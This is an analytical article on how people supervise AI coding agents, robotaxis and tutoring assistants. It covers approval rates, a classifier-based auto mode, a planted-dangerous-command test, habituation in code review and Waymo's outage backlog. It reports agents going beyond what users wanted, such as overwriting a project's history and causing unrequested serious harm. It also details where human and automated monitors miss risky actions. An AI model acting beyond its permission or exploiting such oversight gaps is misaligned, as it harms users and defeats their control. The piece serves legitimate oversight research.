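Developers' logs cover routine use, which accident investigators rarely study, and can show whether people keep to the role the software sets for them. Some of the most detailed published figures come from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, the agent by default required the user's approval before every file change and command, which put the user in the loop. Users could also turn off the approval prompts, which put them on the loop if they kept watching.

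### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

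Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving each action to active monitoring. But the rise from 5 to 9 percent doesn't show that experienced users object more often overall, because new users can refuse an action at the prompt, and refusals don't count as interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who quit after 20.

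People interrupted the agent mostly to get the work done. In 32 percent of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about preventing harm, though some corrections may have prevented it.

An interruption rate can't show whether people stop the right actions. Suppose two users each interrupt nine turns in a hundred. One stops the only dangerous command, while the other stops nine commands for being slow and misses the dangerous one.

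The agent also changed the user's role by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is a form of adaptive automation triggered by the agent's own uncertainty. It helps only if the agent stops at the right moments, and Anthropic cautions that it may not.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every agent action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The usage figures alone don't support it, because they show what people prefer but don't measure how many bad actions people catch.

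### Nearly everyone presses "approve"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If 30 of 1,000 commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves the other 970, or 97 percent. A reviewer who rejects 30 commands at random has the same approval rate but would catch about one of the bad ones.

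Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with commands as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Users began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. An agent that requires human approval by default may therefore have no approver in a large share of its sessions.

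### A planted dangerous command

To find out what approvers catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a separate AI check that blocks risky actions and allows the rest.

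The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. The published counts imply the following overlap.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

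Fatigue explains only part of this. Even early in a session, testers blocked just about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, and that fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose, so engineers protecting their own company's data might do better. The study is strong evidence that routine approval can fail, but it compares a human approver only with an automatic one. It had no group that watched the agent and could interrupt it, so it can't show that a human on the loop would have caught more.

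An earlier test used 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook the user's request for consent. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users can judge such cases better because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action.

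Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the planted command, because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, auto mode would have had a slightly higher rate of harmful sessions overall.

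In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The user's role can change during a session, because the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Seven months of code review

People who review an agent's finished code have more time than people answering prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from AI agents. The changes were for public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, over about seven months in 2025.

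Reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The typical delay before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute mainly to changes waiting longer in the queue.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers got used to the agents and looked less carefully. They checked several alternatives:

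- The changes had not become smaller, so they were probably not easier to review for that reason.
- Approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date.
- In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

But the last result could also be explained by an improvement in the agents' code, and the researchers have no direct measure of its quality. They put some weight on the finding that reviewers whose approvals rose more also tended to cut their comments more. That is hard to interpret, since reviewers might approve more and comment less either because they were checking less carefully or because better code gave them less to criticize.

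Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend alongside data on defects found later. The defect data would also help researchers, because a rise in defects among approved changes would be much better evidence of declining scrutiny than a fall in comments.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street.

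Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car first sent a remote worker a request to confirm its planned move, which put the worker in the loop for that crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service and that they had worked in smaller outages.

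At first the cars operated well. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director later told city supervisors the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening. More cars reached junctions where the traffic lights were out and sent requests for help, which overloaded the remote workers. Cars waiting for a response added to existing traffic jams. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so workers who dealt with each car separately might have struggled to clear them.

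Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in groups.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Dividing the stoppages by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because one car could stop several times and ordinary congestion may have caused some of the stops.

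The backlog also affected emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency personnel waited 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo told the state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's filing to the regulator mentions three events that directly affected the fire department, but says the city's records are incomplete.

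### How many remote workers are enough

The power cut shows why a ratio of workers to cars can be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, and that each request takes one minute to answer. If each car asks for help once every ten hours on a normal day, the company gets 100 requests an hour, enough to keep fewer than two workers busy.

Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, but the workers can answer only 20. The backlog would grow until about 600 of the 1,000 cars were standing still, each waiting about half an hour. It would then stop growing, unlike the backlog in the earlier queue model, because waiting cars send no new requests.

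The company could hire another 30 workers, who would have almost nothing to do on most days, or it could cut the number of requests. Waymo's main technical change took the second approach by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if each car asked only once every two hours, the workers would get about eight requests a minute and could easily keep up.

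Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. It is still one of the clearest field examples of the problem that critics of fixed roles describe. The confirmation rule suited occasional uncertainty in single cars, but failed when one event caused uncertainty in many cars at once. Waiting is normally safe when nobody answers, but a waiting car can block a fire engine.

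Letting the cars go ahead unless a remote worker objected would also have been risky, because police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions. A car might have driven on against an officer's signal while the workers were busy with other cars. Waymo's account doesn't include how often workers told a car not to cross, so there is no way to judge how much safety the checks provided.

### Finding out afterwards

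Some supervisors see an action only after it has happened. For example, if an AI agent submits a false report through a public website and its developer finds out two months later, the developer can change the agent to prevent another false report but can no longer stop the first.

The weakness of asynchronous override is that a supervisor can correct only future behaviour. A delay in correction matters more if the mistake recurs. An agent that made the same mistake every week would make it eight or nine times in two months. A list of the mistakes that reviewers found can't show what share they missed.

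Delayed review can also be discouraging. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors' job included reading at least five anonymised conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and writing feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. Although their role was to supervise the assistant, their feedback led to only one change in it during the term, in week nine.

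The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone with authority over the course has to choose the standard.

In week nine the researchers also added new features to the interface. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for discussing them with one another, but remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study is useful evidence about what makes this kind of supervision tedious, but it followed only eight people, who had the new features for about three weeks. It did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

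### What practitioners expect

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and government. Nearly all agreed that a human in the loop was the current default, and many expected to move towards a human on the loop, who can override the system's actions rather than having to approve them.

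A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start, gradually releasing control as confidence grew. The consultant also described a case in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. During a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency shutdown.

Other limits are legal or organisational. One bank required a human in the loop for all its AI systems. A defence practitioner said that national law, not the technology, kept a person responsible for lethal decisions, and expected the law to change quickly in a war.

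The interviews show that the move is a common plan, at least among the experts the researchers reached through their networks and referrals, but not that it is safe. Several practitioners said that checking AI output was becoming more than their staff could handle, so some organisations may stop approving output because they can't keep up, whether or not they have good reason to trust the system.

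### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents produce more than a person can check, so people start approving by habit. People also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose practice. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful checking even less likely.

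Mitchell and colleagues' paper reviews other people's research and adds no new data. It presents substantial evidence that people over-rely on automation. The evidence for lasting harm to agents' supervisors is weaker, because much of it comes from self-reports or from related activities, such as writing essays with AI. The training loop is a hypothesis. From this evidence, they argue that current ways of building and using agents harm effective oversight, and that developers should treat supervisors' mental needs as being as important as the agents' abilities.

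They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that an agent acts while a search engine only returns results. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They seem to dismiss adaptation too quickly, since experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised, although nobody has shown that they became better at it.

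Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which gives the argument some support. But the decline could be ordinary tiredness, which a break might cure. Bosch and colleagues' interviews come closer to supporting the long-term claim. A banking practitioner described employees who had handed their core thinking to AI and could no longer evaluate its output critically, but this is one person's impression, not a test of anyone's skill.

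Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations include regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether supervisors notice them. Planted errors can show whether supervisors are paying attention, which approval logs can't. An organisation could test the same people this way over many months, at the start and end of shifts. If they missed more errors only at the end of shifts, they would need more breaks. If they also missed more at the start of shifts as the months passed, while the errors stayed equally hard to spot, that would be much better evidence that supervising was weakening their skills.
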